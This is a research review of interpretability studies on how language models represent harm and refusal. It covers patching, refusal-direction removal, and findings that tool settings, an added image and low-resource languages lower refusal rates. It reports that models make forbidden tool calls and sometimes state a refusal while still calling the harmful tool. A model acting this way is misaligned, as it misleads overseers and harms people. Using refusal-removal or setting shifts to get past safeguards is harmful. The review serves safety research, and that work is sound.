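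Some of this pattern comes from the prompts. It was already visible at the start of training, before the model had learned anything about harm. Near that point, the directions had AUROCs of about 0.9 on new prompts from the same collection, but the AUROCs fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model rewrote the test prompts in different words. Even untrained networks give different words different activations, so vocabulary alone can separate the prompts. By the end of training, the directions worked well on the rewritten prompts too. The arrangement of the categories changed most in the first part of training and was fairly stable afterwards, so the final pattern probably reflects more than vocabulary.

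*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a more unified structure. The directions of its 55 probes, each for a specific kind of harm, lie in a low-dimensional space with one dominant direction. Steering along that direction reduced harmful output.

A dominant vector may be less informative than it seems. If 55 directions are all measured from the same harmless average, even unrelated harms can have pairwise cosines of about 0.5, as Joad and colleagues' kinds of refusal do. The largest component would then account for (1 + 54 × 0.5)/55 = 51% of the total, and each of the others for less than 1%. Whether this applies to the 55 probes depends on how much their harmless prompts overlapped, but 51% is a baseline for judging the dominant vector's share.

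In another test of whether harm lies along one direction, Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means from the max-pooled activations of raw prompts, then optimised a new direction. The new direction averaged an AUROC of only 0.60 across the four chat models. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the harm signal is concentrated along the removed direction.

However, the removal makes the harmful and harmless averages identical, so a large drop in AUROC is almost guaranteed. For example, in a hypothetical model, violence might move a prompt from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and fraud might move it to (0, 4). With equal numbers of each, the harmful average is (1.5, 2), which gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction leaves violence at (1.92, −1.44), fraud at (−1.92, 1.44) and harmless prompts at (0, 0). The two kinds of harmful prompt then lie on opposite sides of the harmless ones, so no single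 direction can rank them all above the harmless prompts. The AUROC falls to 0.5, even though this model has two perpendicular harm directions.

Different directions for different harms don't rule out a general one. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their kinds of truth together performed about as well on each kind as a probe trained on that kind alone. This held even though probes trained only on ordinary kinds of truth transferred poorly to sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). Harm may have a similar structure, with a general direction alongside narrower ones. If so, a narrower direction, such as the one for violence, could be much closer to the refusal direction even if the general one has a low cosine with it.

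## What the refusal decision takes from the model's sense of harm

Angles and correlations can't show whether a model uses one signal to compute another, so researchers also change one signal and measure the other. Reblitz-Richardson, who partially replicated the reply inversion test with mixed results, also ran a larger study of what refusal depends on. A chat model can judge whether an action is right or wrong, so it represents a good deal about fairness, honesty and cruelty. Its refusals could depend on all of this, or only on a signal that the request is harmful.

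The study covered OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. Its main experiment used OLMo-3.

### Swapping activations between matched requests

In interchange patching, also called activation patching, an experimenter runs a model on two matched requests and saves the activations. The experimenter then reruns the first request, replacing some of its activations with those from the second. If the output moves towards what the second request produces, those activations carry information that the output depends on. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's illustrative pairs, one request asks for help embezzling an employer's money and the other asks for help managing it honestly.

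A patch can also be partial. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the activations for the two requests, and let the columns of *P* be perpendicular unit vectors that span some subspace. The patched activation is

*h*₁ + *PP*′(*h*₂ − *h*₁)

which has the second request's values inside the subspace and the first request's values everywhere else. Dividing the effect of this partial patch by the effect of patching everything gives the transfer. A transfer of 0 means that the subspace carries nothing the output depends on, and a transfer of 1 means that it accounts for the whole effect.

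Suppose an activation has two entries, harm and dishonesty, which are (4, 2) for the embezzlement request and (0, 0) for the honest one. Suppose also that the refusal signal equals the harm entry and moral disapproval equals the sum of both. Replacing both of the embezzlement request's entries with the honest request's lowers refusal by 4 and disapproval by 6. Replacing only the harm entry lowers each by 4, so the transfer, the fraction of the full swap's effect, is 1 for refusal and 0.67 for disapproval. Adding the dishonesty entry to the swap raises the transfer for disapproval to 1 and leaves it unchanged for refusal. Reblitz-Richardson looked for this pattern in a real model.

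*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, mentions an argument that patching is better than adding noise or constants because patched components only take values the model would really produce. Partial patches lose some of that advantage, because no request may exist that would produce the same mixture of two activations.

They can also overstate an effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction, and methods that train a subspace to have a large effect tend to find such parts. Reblitz-Richardson avoided this problem by choosing the subspaces for their content rather than their effects.

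### The moral subspace

Reblitz-Richardson used three datasets to find directions for moral content. Moral Stories describes everyday actions, such as a driver stopping to help a fallen cyclist. Understanding Fables contains short tales with a moral, and ETHICS contains everyday first-person statements. For each dataset, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation on neutral texts from the average on morally loaded ones. These three differences span the three-dimensional "moral subspace".

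The three directions were related but distinct. The fables direction had a cosine of 0.53 with a pooled moral direction, compared with 0.36 for the ETHICS direction. The same author's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. The probes for these six had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26.

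The main experiment needed a subspace that could have more than three dimensions, so Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of moral and neutral texts, computed the difference within each pair, and ranked directions by how much the differences varied along them. The patches used the top 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions. Reblitz-Richardson also calls the resulting subspace a moral subspace, although it differs from the three-dataset version.

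As evidence that the sixteen dimensions represent morality, Reblitz-Richardson reports that they capture 99% of the average moral-neutral difference. But the first dimension alone captures 97%, so the other fifteen add only two percentage points. Those fifteen mostly capture how the pairs differ from each other, which could include subject or style as well as morality. Patching random directions had almost no effect, so the number of dimensions can't explain the results below. Directions for some ordinary, non-moral kind of content would have been a stronger control.

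### Judgement keeps rising, refusal levels off

Reblitz-Richardson ran the experiment on 23 pairs of requests, repeated it on 19 new pairs, and pooled the results. These are the transfers for OLMo-3.

| Dimensions swapped | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
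| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

Both columns of transfers measure shifts in activations rather than counting replies. "Refusal" is the shift along the refusal direction at the template token before the reply, and "judgement" is the shift along a direction that separates approving from disapproving verdicts. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests on a graded test set, so a count of refusals might have had little room to change.

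Transfer to judgement rises with each widening of the patch, while transfer to refusal stops rising after three dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal draws on a narrow part of the moral content that judgement uses. However, the evidence for a difference between the two is weaker than the table suggests. The only difference reported with an interval is from the three-dataset subspace, where transfer to judgement exceeded transfer to refusal by 0.21 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.39). The interval includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the question would take about 140 pairs. The larger gap in the bottom row, 0.42, has no interval.

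The paper relies instead on the refusal column, arguing that the interval around its plateau excludes the judgement curve. This holds at 8 and 16 dimensions but not at 3, where the judgement value of 0.46 lies just inside the refusal interval. The argument also treats the judgement values as exact. In the companion paper on methods, Reblitz-Richardson tells researchers to compare two effects by putting an interval on their difference, and by that standard the comparison between refusal and judgement is unresolved.

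The replication covers only the refusal half of the pattern. The judgement values are identical for the original pairs, the new pairs and the pooled set because they all come from one shared set of pairs. Refusal levelled off again, at about 0.20, in the 19 new pairs, but the result from those pairs alone was inconclusive.

The gap between refusal and judgement also depends on the layer. The figures in the table come from layer 16. When Reblitz-Richardson patched OLMo-3 at layer 12, the transfer was 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, so most of the gap disappeared. The plateau in refusal seems real at layer 16, but I would not conclude much from the size of the gap.

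A flat curve also doesn't show what the extra dimensions do. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of perpendicular directions add, so some of the thirteen dimensions after the third could raise refusal while others lower it by the same amount. The small fall from 0.27 to 0.22 may be a sign of this or just noise.

### How much of refusal comes from harm

Reblitz-Richardson also patched a single harm direction, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. Patching this direction alone gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, slightly more than patching all sixteen moral dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore claims that refusal depends on a "harm percept" and little else in the moral subspace.

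Harm is the largest single contributor to the refusal decision identified in Reblitz-Richardson's study, but others are plausible. A transfer of 0.33 leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the three-dataset subspace and patched what remained, refusal still moved about half as much as before. This remaining effect was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, although its interval excluded zero.

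An incomplete transfer doesn't prove that refusal has other inputs, though. Suppose refusal depends on a single axis and two matched requests differ only along it, by a distance *D*. If the experimenter patches along a direction at an angle θ to that axis, the activation moves by *D* cos θ along the patched direction. Only a fraction cos θ of this movement lies along the true axis, so

transfer = cos² θ

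A transfer of 0.33 then corresponds to an angle of 55 degrees. The harm direction was measured in the request, and the refusal signal at the template token before the reply. When Llorente-Saguer measured one harm contrast in two such places, the directions were 73 degrees apart, which would reduce the transfer to 0.09. A model with one harm axis could therefore produce a transfer of 0.33 if the experimenter measured it in the wrong place.

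Steering gives some independent evidence. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi steered the same model along harm directions, using a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. The unsteered model refused about 31% of them. Adding a harm direction made it refuse nearly all of them at some strengths, but subtracting one reduced refusals only modestly. Pace et al. suggest that harm is one input to refusal among others.

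This fits the patching result. The subtraction was also large enough for a fair test, since subtracting the full difference in means moves the average harmful request to where the average harmless one was. But if the model stored harm along several directions, the others would still encode that the request is harmful after one was subtracted, and refusal might depend only on the model's sense of harm.

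### Checking a small cosine

One figure in Reblitz-Richardson's paper shows how to check whether a low cosine is meaningful. It compares OLMo-3 before and after chat training. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the base model. That direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction.

Noisy averages could have lowered this. To estimate the noise, Reblitz-Richardson split the prompts into random halves 200 times, computed each direction from both halves, and measured how well the two versions agreed. Half the prompts give a noisier direction than all of them, so split-half agreement understates the reliability of the full estimate. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

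reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

where *r* is the agreement between halves. If the halves agree at 0.70, the full estimate has a reliability of 0.82. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies the same formula to a different problem, how consistently irrelevant context changes a model's answers.

For OLMo-3, the reliability of both directions was 0.99. Correcting for attenuation raises the cosine between them only from 0.155 to 0.156, so random noise explains almost none of its distance from 1. But a split-half check can't detect a bias that affects both halves, such as one from the full stops that end AdvBench's prompts.

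Reblitz-Richardson compared the cosine with those given by random directions that had the same covariance as the activations. Purely random directions would be too easy a standard, because real activations vary mostly along a few directions and any two averages are likely to differ along those. Ninety-five percent of the resulting cosines were below 0.070. The measured value is about twice that, so the base model's direction is weakly related to the later refusal direction.

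Such a null distribution can be misleading when one entry of the residual stream holds much of the variance. A single entry holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, so random directions matched to these activations nearly all point along that entry. In one comparison, the 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.995 for Qwen and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.26 for OLMo-3. A cosine of 0.9 between two concepts in Qwen would therefore not be unusual. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation, as Tsatsos did for harm probes, removes much of the problem.

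Reblitz-Richardson infers from the cosine of 0.155 that chat training builds the refusal signal almost from scratch, and contrasts it with the moral subspace, whose cosine with its final form reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. But the 0.999 comes from within pretraining, whereas the 0.155 comes from the step to chat training. Over that step, the moral subspace's cosine fell to 0.757. This comparison is fairer, and it still shows a much larger change for refusal.

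The refusal direction changes in other models too. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found very low cosines between the direction's base and chat versions, and the base version was of limited use for steering the chat models. But a change in direction doesn't necessarily mean a new concept. Pace and colleagues found that OLMo's harm directions also shifted more at the start of chat training than at any other point they compared. The choice of token may contribute too, because Reblitz-Richardson measured both refusal directions at a chat-template token, and a base model has had little training on chat templates.

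### A token with few dimensions

At the template token before the reply, low overlap is even harder to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations use there with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one of the perpendicular directions that principal component analysis finds. Two equal variances give a PR of 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

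At this token, the PR was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 12.8 in GPT-OSS, 10.2 in Llama and 8.6 in Qwen. Among the words of the text, the PR was above 33 in all three models with a reported value. The information that shapes the first word of the reply seems to pass through a space with about 8 to 15 effective dimensions.

In so few dimensions, even unrelated directions overlap a good deal. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of the length of each of OLMo-3's three moral directions lay in the space spanned by the other two. At this token the values ranged from 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with matching covariance. The test could not detect moral content in directions built from moral texts, so a low score for the refusal direction would not show that it lacked moral content.

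Reblitz-Richardson accepts this but considers it safe to compare two directions at the token directly by their cosine. In OLMo-3, the cosine between the refusal and moral judgement directions was 0.10, against a 95th percentile of 0.41 for random pairs. This rules out a strong alignment, but the paper goes too far in interpreting it as active separation between the two decisions. If the random cosines are roughly normal around zero, more than a third of them would be 0.10 or smaller in magnitude.

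### Two cosines for the same model

GPT-OSS has two very different cosines for harm and refusal, 0.16 and 0.977. On its own, 0.16 looks like strong support for two axes, and 0.977 looks like near-proof of one.

The cosine of 0.16 is between a harm direction measured at the request and a refusal direction measured at a later token. Llorente-Saguer showed that measuring the same concept at different tokens can lower the cosine. For the 0.977, both directions were measured at the request. The refused prompts were mostly the harmful ones, so the contrast used for refusal was largely the one used for harm. Reblitz-Richardson calls a conclusion from this value close to tautological and doesn't rely on it.

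In GPT-OSS's reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, the cosine between harm and refusal was 0.49, compared with 0.13 between refusal and the moral content that remains after harm is removed. This is the best available evidence that GPT-OSS's refusals depend more on harm than on wider moral content, but it is only a correlation, and Reblitz-Richardson has not run the patching experiment on this model.

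GPT-OSS reasons in words, which allows a behavioural test of whether a view about harm changes refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tried. Arguments that harmful requests were benign changed six out of ten refusals, and five out of ten on a repeat. These results seem to support the sequence account. But the example argument for treating a harmless request as harmful also includes the statement that the safe action is to decline, so it supplies the decision as well as the harm judgement. A better test would use arguments only about harm and let the model decide whether to refuse.

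### Llama and Qwen

The patching results look different in other model families. Here "moral content" is the widest subspace patched in each model, and the Qwen judgement figure is calculated from the reported gap of 0.12.

| Model and layer | Moral content to refusal | Moral content to judgement | Harm direction alone to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
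| Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

In Llama, moral content affected refusal at least as much as it affected judgement. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content. To test whether this content was just several kinds of harm, Reblitz-Richardson built a four-dimensional harm subspace from requests of increasing severity. It captured 21% of the moral content that drove refusal, no more than a subspace built from positive and negative sentiment, which captured 24%.

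Llama's refusal depends more on both harm and other moral content than OLMo-3's does, at least at the layers compared. The harm direction alone had a transfer of 0.59 in Llama and 0.33 in OLMo-3.

Layer 12 was a deliberate choice, though the paper acknowledges that other layers were possible. Swapping in a harmless twin's content lowered Llama's refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but barely changed it at layer 16, apparently because the refusal decision came before that layer. The same swap still affected OLMo-3's refusal signal at layer 16. Patching both models only at layer 16 would therefore have shown a difference in timing that could be mistaken for a difference in what refusal depends on.

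Qwen lies in between. Its refusal transfer of 0.54 was above the 0.38 from harm alone, and only 0.6% of resamples fitted the pattern in which refusal stops at harm. But the gap between its judgement and refusal was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25 over 19 pairs, so the paper calls the result indeterminate. That seems right, but the OLMo-3 result at layer 12 should be called indeterminate too. The gap there was 0.10, and the paper counts it as evidence that OLMo-3's refusal is narrower than its judgement.

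### Does judgement survive the loss of refusal?

Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts remain easy to detect from a model's activations after refusal is removed. Reblitz-Richardson tested moral judgement more broadly, measuring its accuracy on 48 short scenarios before and after the removal.

In OLMo-3, refusals on one set of requests fell from 25% to zero, while judgement accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Elsewhere the paper reports that accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.79. Since there were 48 scenarios, these changes amount to one or two answers. Qwen's accuracy fell from 0.875 to 0.812, which was within the range of a random control.

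Llama lost more accuracy, falling from 0.75 to 0.604, or from 36 correct answers to 29, though it still refused nearly half of the harmful requests. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. With the refusal direction removed at half strength, Llama already gave four fewer correct answers while still refusing 90% of the requests. So its judgement can't have worsened because it stopped refusing. More likely, the direction that Reblitz-Richardson labelled "refusal" also carries information that Llama uses for moral judgement.

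This agrees with the patching results for Llama. It doesn't show that judgement and refusal are one quantity in Llama, because removing a direction that mixed two quantities would do the same damage. Depth could also contribute to the difference between the models, since the removed direction came from layer 13 in Llama and layer 19 in OLMo-3.

The sequence account needs a test in both directions, and one on OLMo-3 found that judgement affected refusal but refusal had no detectable effect on judgement. Removing the moral judgement direction at one layer raised refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 74%, while removing five random directions changed no refusal decisions. Removing the refusal direction at the same layer left judgement accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.750 compared with 0.742.

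The sequence account predicts this asymmetry. A model that has lost part of its moral judgement should refuse fewer harmful requests, but all twelve changed decisions went towards refusing. Removing the refusal direction at this one layer changed 50 of 100 decisions, and 33 of those were new refusals, which is also unexpected. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the judgement direction feeds the refusal decision or merely lies close to something that does.

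### Family or training?

Reblitz-Richardson's four models differ in developer, size, vocabulary and training, so comparing them can't show why refusal depends on different things in different models. Other comparisons also find differences between model families. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports that the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for refusing harmless ones have a cosine similarity of 0.90 in Gemma-3 but only 0.67 in Llama. A researcher who studied only Gemma-3 might well treat over-refusal as ordinary refusal applied to the wrong requests.

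The training method alone can change the refusal direction within one model family. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared three ways of training base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: imitating example answers, imitating answers with added written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. In all three families, the refusal direction differed between methods, and the one from training on reasoning differed most from the others. In Gemma, all three directions partly converged again in the middle layers, while in Qwen only two did. The methods were not perfectly matched, because the preference method used about 11,000 prompts and the others used 20,000.

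So there is no single answer yet to what refusal takes from a model's sense of harm. Harm contributed to refusal in all three models that Reblitz-Richardson patched, with transfers from 0.33 to 0.59 for one direction. The contribution of other moral content seems to vary, which could be due to the model family, the training or the layer. Patching the nine models from *Beyond Shallow Alignment* at matched depths would help separate these causes, because each family in that paper has the same base model trained in three ways.

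## Same request, different refusal: answer formats, tools and languages

Researchers can keep the model and the request fixed and change only the setting, such as the language, the answer format or the tools available. If refusal falls while the harm signal stays the same, harm recognition and refusal can't be on a single axis, unless the threshold for refusing has also moved.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, using eight open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a test set for models that act as agents. An agent can write tool calls, which are structured commands that other software carries out, for example to send an email or book a hotel.

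Each request appeared in five settings. The first was an ordinary chat. The second added a system prompt describing the model as an autonomous assistant, but supplied no tools. The third and fourth listed tools but asked for an answer in prose, and in the fourth the system prompt also urged the model to use the tools. The fifth told the model to carry out the request with the tools. The table gives the refusal rates on harmful requests for three of the models.

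| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools listed | Tools listed and urged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |

Across the eight models, the refusal rate fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points between the first setting and the last. The agent prompt alone made little difference, so the fall began when tools were added. *Mind the GAP* (2026) had earlier reported that refusals in text often fail to carry over to tool calls.

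Part of the fall may come from the scoring. A language model judged the replies in the first two settings, but in the other three the researchers checked for a call to the relevant tool. The scoring rule changed at the same step where refusal began to fall, and the two rules can disagree. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of harmful calls to a retrieval tool came with a written refusal in the same turn. Someone reading only the text would count those turns as refusals, even though the model called the tool.

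The last two columns of the table use the same scoring rule, but refusal still fell between them by 43.5 points in Qwen3-32B, 29.9 in Llama-3.1-8B and only 7 in Gemma. Llama's final figure may also be too low because the test stopped after one exchange. On a somewhat larger set of requests, Llama refused 7.5% in a single exchange but ended 31.6% of longer tasks with a refusal.

### One harm score, two thresholds

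Suppose a model gives every request a harm score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for harmless requests and 2.5 for harmful ones. In chat, the model refuses any request that scores above 1, so it refuses 93% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. With tools, the threshold rises to 2.5, and the rates fall to 50% and 1%. A request that scores 2 in both settings gets a refusal in chat and a tool call when the model has tools.

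This model needs only one harm score, but the threshold is a second quantity, which depends on the setting rather than the request. The sequence account includes such a movable threshold, but other changes can produce the same fall in refusals of harmful requests.

| | Average score, harmful | Average score, harmless | Threshold | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 93% | 16% |
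| Higher threshold | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 50% | 1% |
| All scores lower | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 50% | 1% |
| Harm less distinct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 16% |

Refusals of harmless requests reveal the last case, in which harmful requests have become harder to tell from harmless ones. We can distinguish the two middle rows only by looking at the activations.

Gupta and Tanwisuth found the same pattern as in those two rows when they varied the system prompts of 13 models. The average threshold *c* was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was higher with the answering prompts in all 13 models. Changes in *d′*, the separation between harmful and harmless requests, were smaller and less consistent. At a *d′* of about 2.4, this shift in threshold would lower refusals of harmful requests from 82% to 74%, and of harmless ones from 7% to 4%.

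The statistics *d′* and *c* can't show that a model has a single harm score, because the theory behind them assumes a single axis. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, signal detection theory describes an observer who compares "a scalar amount of evidence" with a threshold. Anyone can calculate *d′* and *c* from two refusal rates, however many quantities produced those rates.

### Comparing requests with the same harm score

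To look for a threshold inside the models, Rodríguez and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the reply. They computed a harm direction from the chat and tool versions together, after subtracting each version's average activation so that the direction would not simply separate chat from tools. Each request's harm score was the projection of its activation onto this direction. They plotted the refusal rate against this score for each version and defined the threshold as the score at which the model refused half the time.

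All eight models had a higher refusal threshold with tools than in chat. With tools, refusal rose sharply at a certain score, from a low rate to a much higher one. In chat, five of the models refused even the lowest-scoring harmful requests more than half the time, so their chat thresholds lie below the range of the data. Refusal rates in chat and with tools differed most for the lowest-scoring third of requests, by 43 to 98 percentage points.

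In the seven models other than gpt-oss-20b, though, 81% to 100% of requests scored lower on harm in their tool version than in their chat version. Rodríguez and colleagues reply that tools did not affect harm specifically, because activations moved about as far along random directions. But if refusal depends on the harm score, a lower score will reduce refusals even if the rest of the activations moved too.

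The matched comparison is a better reply. Tools usually lower a request's score, so when a tool request and a chat request have equal scores, the tool request generally has the more harmful content. The model still refuses it less often, so lower scores can't account for the whole gap.

The comparison also assumes that one direction measures harm equally well in both versions. Harm directions estimated separately for each version had cosines of 0.22 to 0.71, while repeated estimates within one version agreed at 0.94 to 0.99. The models still had much of the same information in both versions, since a direction fitted on chat separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But two requests with equal scores on the common direction could differ in whatever part of the harm signal controls refusal.

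### Why harm and refusal line up here

One result favours a single axis. Where the researchers could estimate both a harm direction and a refusal direction, the cosine between them was 76% to 97% of the maximum the measurement allowed.

That ceiling is below 1 because both directions are noisy estimates. Suppose repeated estimates of the harm direction have a cosine of 0.98 with each other, and repeated estimates of the refusal direction have a cosine of 0.80. Even if harm and refusal shared a single true direction, the cosine between their estimates would be only about √(0.98 × 0.80) = 0.89. An observed cosine of 0.80 would then be about 90% of the ceiling.

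Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2, but they measured harm at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template. Here, both directions came from the token just before the reply. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, also measured both at a single token and found cosines of 0.69 to 0.86 across five models. The choice of token probably accounts for much of the disagreement, given that Llorente-Saguer found an angle of 73 degrees between two measurements of one harm contrast.

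The high values are also less circular than the 0.977 that Reblitz-Richardson dismissed in GPT-OSS. Both tool studies computed the refusal direction by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmful ones, so the harm label was the same on both sides. The high values are also unlikely to come from a few very large entries, which can inflate cosines in Llama models, because the chat and tool harm directions in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine of only 0.22.

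A movable threshold would produce this alignment too. Let the refusal signal be

refusal signal = harm score − threshold

Chat and tool use each have a constant threshold, so within either setting the refusal signal rises and falls exactly with the harm score. Among harmful requests, the refused ones have higher harm scores, and the difference between refused and answered requests points along the harm direction. The threshold's effect is visible only when we compare chat with tool use, but Rodríguez and colleagues subtracted each version's average before computing the directions they compared. If a model stores the threshold as a constant offset, that subtraction removes it. The high cosine is therefore good evidence that harm and refusal lie close to one line within a setting, but it doesn't show that they stay aligned when the setting changes.

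Gupta and colleagues wrote matched chat and tool versions of 384 harmful requests. Among requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to a forbidden tool call under ordinary tool prompts. They then measured activations along what they call a refusal direction, though it separates harmful from harmless requests. In four of the five models, the projection onto this direction was lower with tools than in chat. Intervening on the harm score gives a more direct test than measuring it.

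Restoring the projection to its chat value prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma-3-27B, mostly because the models then made no call at all. This fall in the projection therefore does not fully explain the unsafe calls. A higher threshold could explain those that remained, as could harm information in other directions or layers, because the researchers restored only one number at one layer. The wording of the requests also changed between versions, whereas in AgentHarm the researchers kept each request unchanged and added instructions around it.

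### A blank picture after the request

Changing a system prompt can affect how a model represents the request that follows. Text added after the request leaves the activations at the request's own tokens unchanged at every layer, because a language model processes tokens from left to right.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to requests that never mentioned one. They tested 17 models that accept both images and text, five of them with and without written reasoning. The image clearly changed the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 resulting configurations, making ten stricter and seven more lenient. Qwen3-VL-2B, for example, refused 40% of harmless requests without the image and 74% with it, while its refusals of harmful requests rose from 90% to 97%. In all 14 configurations where refusal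 rates clearly changed for both harmless and harmful requests, the two rates moved in the same direction.

The image followed the request in 19 configurations, and the threshold moved in 14 of those. The harm signal at the last token of the request, where Zhao and colleagues measured it, must have been exactly the same because the image came later. This is the clearest available case of refusal changing while an earlier harm signal stays fixed. However, the model might estimate harm again at tokens after the image, and a defender of the one-axis account could say that this later estimate changed.

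Zhang and colleagues also measured the refusal signal at the last token before the reply. In three of five models, the signal and refusals rose or fell together, but in the other two, refusals changed without a matching change in the signal. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they took the average change the image made to the activations at that token and added it to 100 harmless requests without an image. Refusals rose from 44 to 65, compared with 39 when they added a random change of the same size. Part of the image's effect is therefore present late in the prompt, though the added vector could represent harm, refusal or both.

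### The same request in another language

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* examines Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages, to explain why models answer some harmful requests in Indian languages that they refuse in English. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages, compared with 7% in English.

In its middle layers, Sarvam-30B represented harm along similar directions in English and five Indian languages. At layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had cosines of about 0.95 with each other. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer. This change was largest in the last layers.

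As in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the two directions were measured at different positions. The harm direction came from the prompt, and the refusal direction came from the point where the model gave its verdict after writing out its reasoning. The low cosine alone is therefore weak evidence that harm and refusal are separate axes. Harm scores were also up to 0.95 standard deviations higher when the model refused than when it complied, even though the two directions were almost perpendicular.

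Steering gives better evidence of a connection. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that adding the harm direction at every generated token turned 65% of compliant replies to harmful requests into refusals, compared with about 13% for a random direction. The same steering made the model refuse only 4% of harmless requests. Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the network had no lasting effect on the output. This fits the sequence account, with the refusal taking shape while the model writes.

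Sarvam-30B detects harm in all six languages, but the signal is weaker in the Indian languages. The difference between harmful and harmless activations was about 1.5 to 1.7 times as large in English as in any of them, and a probe for harm was about seven percentage points more accurate in English. The weaker signal could leave more harmful requests below a fixed threshold, so the paper goes too far in concluding that uneven refusal is not a failure to detect harm. Later processing also differs between English and the Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The experts most closely associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages at layer 11, but hardly at all in the last layer.

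*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) gives clearer evidence of lower scores, from a larger comparison of three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plentiful web text, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba and Khmer. In the second group, they still refused only 9.8% of harmless requests on average.

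A harm direction from the first group of languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the second, usually with an AUROC above 0.85, but harmful requests scored lower than in the first group. A classifier with a cut-off set on the first group often did badly on the second. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve it. This suggests that the order of the scores carried over to the second group better than their level did.

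To test whether the lower harm scores caused the missing refusals, Aziz and colleagues added the harm direction to the activations. This restored many refusals. Requests in languages with little web text needed a larger addition to reach their highest refusal rate, as expected if they start further below the threshold. The model still answered some harmful requests, so lower scores aren't the only cause. The paper's title makes too sharp a distinction, because a systematic fall in harm scores is a change in how the model represents the requests.

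### When the answer has to be a single letter

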